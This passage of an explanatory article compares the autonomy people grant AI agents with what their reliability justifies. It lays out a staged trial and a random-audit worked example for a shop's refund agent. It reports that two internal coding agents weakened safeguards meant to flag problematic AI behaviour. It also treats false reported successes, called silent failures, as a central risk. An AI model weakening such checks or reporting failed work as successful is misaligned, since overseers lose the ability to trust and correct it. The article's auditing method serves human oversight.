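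OpenAI's figures are similar. *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. In the November report, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours a day per OpenAI researcher (5.7 eight-hour workdays), far more than one person could watch.

All of these figures measure *autonomy granted*, the amount of work that people let agents do. *Autonomy deserved* is the amount that the agent's success rate, its reporting and the harm its errors could cause would justify. Users may grant more autonomy because agents have improved, but also because checking is tedious, a supplier changed the default settings, or nothing has visibly gone wrong. The absence of visible problems is poor evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy, since undetected failures would look the same.

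Test results and the autonomy agents are given in use can also diverge within one organisation. If researchers at OpenAI left monitoring and serving code equally unsupervised, they would give the same autonomy to tasks with success rates of 79% and 25%. Even at 79%, about one monitoring task in five is left unfinished or needs help, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those failures the agent reports. Greater access can also create risks that a success rate does not measure. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

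To compare the two kinds of autonomy, a company can record two numbers for each kind of task: the share of results that staff use without checking, and the share of reported successes that are false. If staff use most of the agent's results on late claims without checking them, and one in eight of its reported successes is false, they have given the agent more autonomy than its reliability justifies. The first number is easy to get from usage records, but the second requires a trial.

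### Running a trial

A shop could give its refund agent more autonomy in stages:

1. **Run it alongside the clerk.** The clerk handles each request as usual while the agent works on a copy of the database. When their results differ, a second person decides who was right, since the clerk makes mistakes too. This stage costs little beyond the comparisons, but it cannot show how real customers would respond to the agent's messages.
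2. **Let it prepare real refunds.** The agent does everything except send the money, and the clerk approves or corrects each payment. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The shop should record every correction. It can also include a few refunds it knows to be wrong, to find out whether the clerk is still reading them.
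3. **Stop checking one kind of refund.** The shop starts with a kind that has a good record and small losses, such as ordinary refunds under $50. A program picks a random sample of finished refunds for an audit, including those the agent reported as successful. The auditor reaches a verdict from the order, the policy and the payment before reading the agent's report.
4. **Add other kinds one at a time.** Each kind needs its own results before the clerk stops checking it.

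If the supplier changes the model, or the shop changes the prompt, the tools or the refund policy, the shop should rerun a saved set of past requests and compare the results with the earlier ones. For a policy change, it first has to update the correct answers. It should then audit a larger share of real refunds until it has enough new results, because the saved requests may no longer resemble what customers are asking for.

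An error found in an audit is also a reason to check related work. In the records Tang and colleagues studied, 52% of sessions with a problem were followed by another session with a problem in the same project, compared with 34% of sessions without a problem. If the agent refunded the wrong amount for one discounted kettle, the shop should check its other discounted orders.

### What a random audit finds

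Suppose the shop has let the agent handle 4,000 refunds in three months, relying on customer complaints to find errors. The agent reported 100 failures and 3,900 successes. Customers complained about 30 of the reported successes, and all 30 complaints were justified. Those 30 refunds are silent failures because the agent did not report them as failures, even though the shop now knows about them.

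Based on complaints, only 0.8% of the reported successes were false, well below the 2.2% at which checking becomes worthwhile. The shop then audits a random sample of the refunds that drew no complaints, sampling late claims at a higher rate because there are fewer of them.

| | Ordinary refunds | Late claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 3,500 | 400 | 3,900 |
| Justified complaints | 24 | 6 | 30 |
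| No complaint | 3,476 | 394 | 3,870 |
| Audited | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Bad refunds found in the audit | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Estimated bad refunds without a complaint | 35 | 47 | 82 |
| Estimated silent failures | 59 | 53 | 112 |
| Share of reported successes | 1.7% | 13% | 2.9% |

The shop gets the estimates by applying each sample's error rate to all refunds of that kind that drew no complaint. For late claims, this is 12% of 394, or about 47. Adding the six complaints gives 53.

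Complaints had therefore revealed only about a quarter of the silent failures. They also made late claims look safe, with an error rate of 1.5%, when the real rate was probably about 13%. This could easily happen if the agent usually erred by approving claims it should have refused, because those customers would have no reason to complain.

The audit also changes the estimate of *s*. Using complaints alone, the shop would count 30 silent failures and 100 disclosed ones, a silent-failure share of 23%. With the audit, it counts 112 silent failures out of 212 failures, or 53%.

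At the earlier prices, checking a late claim costs $20 and prevents an average loss of about $120, so the clerk should check all of them. Checking an ordinary refund prevents a loss of only about $15, so the shop can leave those unchecked apart from the audit. The audit cost $8,000, compared with $78,000 for checking every reported success.

The result for late claims is secure, because the 95% interval for the audited error rate runs from 7% to 20%. The result for ordinary refunds is less certain, because three errors in 300 could mean an error rate as high as 2.9% among refunds without a complaint. That would bring the total to about 3.6% and make checking worthwhile. The best estimate still favours leaving ordinary refunds unchecked, but a cautious shop would audit more of them first, starting with the largest payments.
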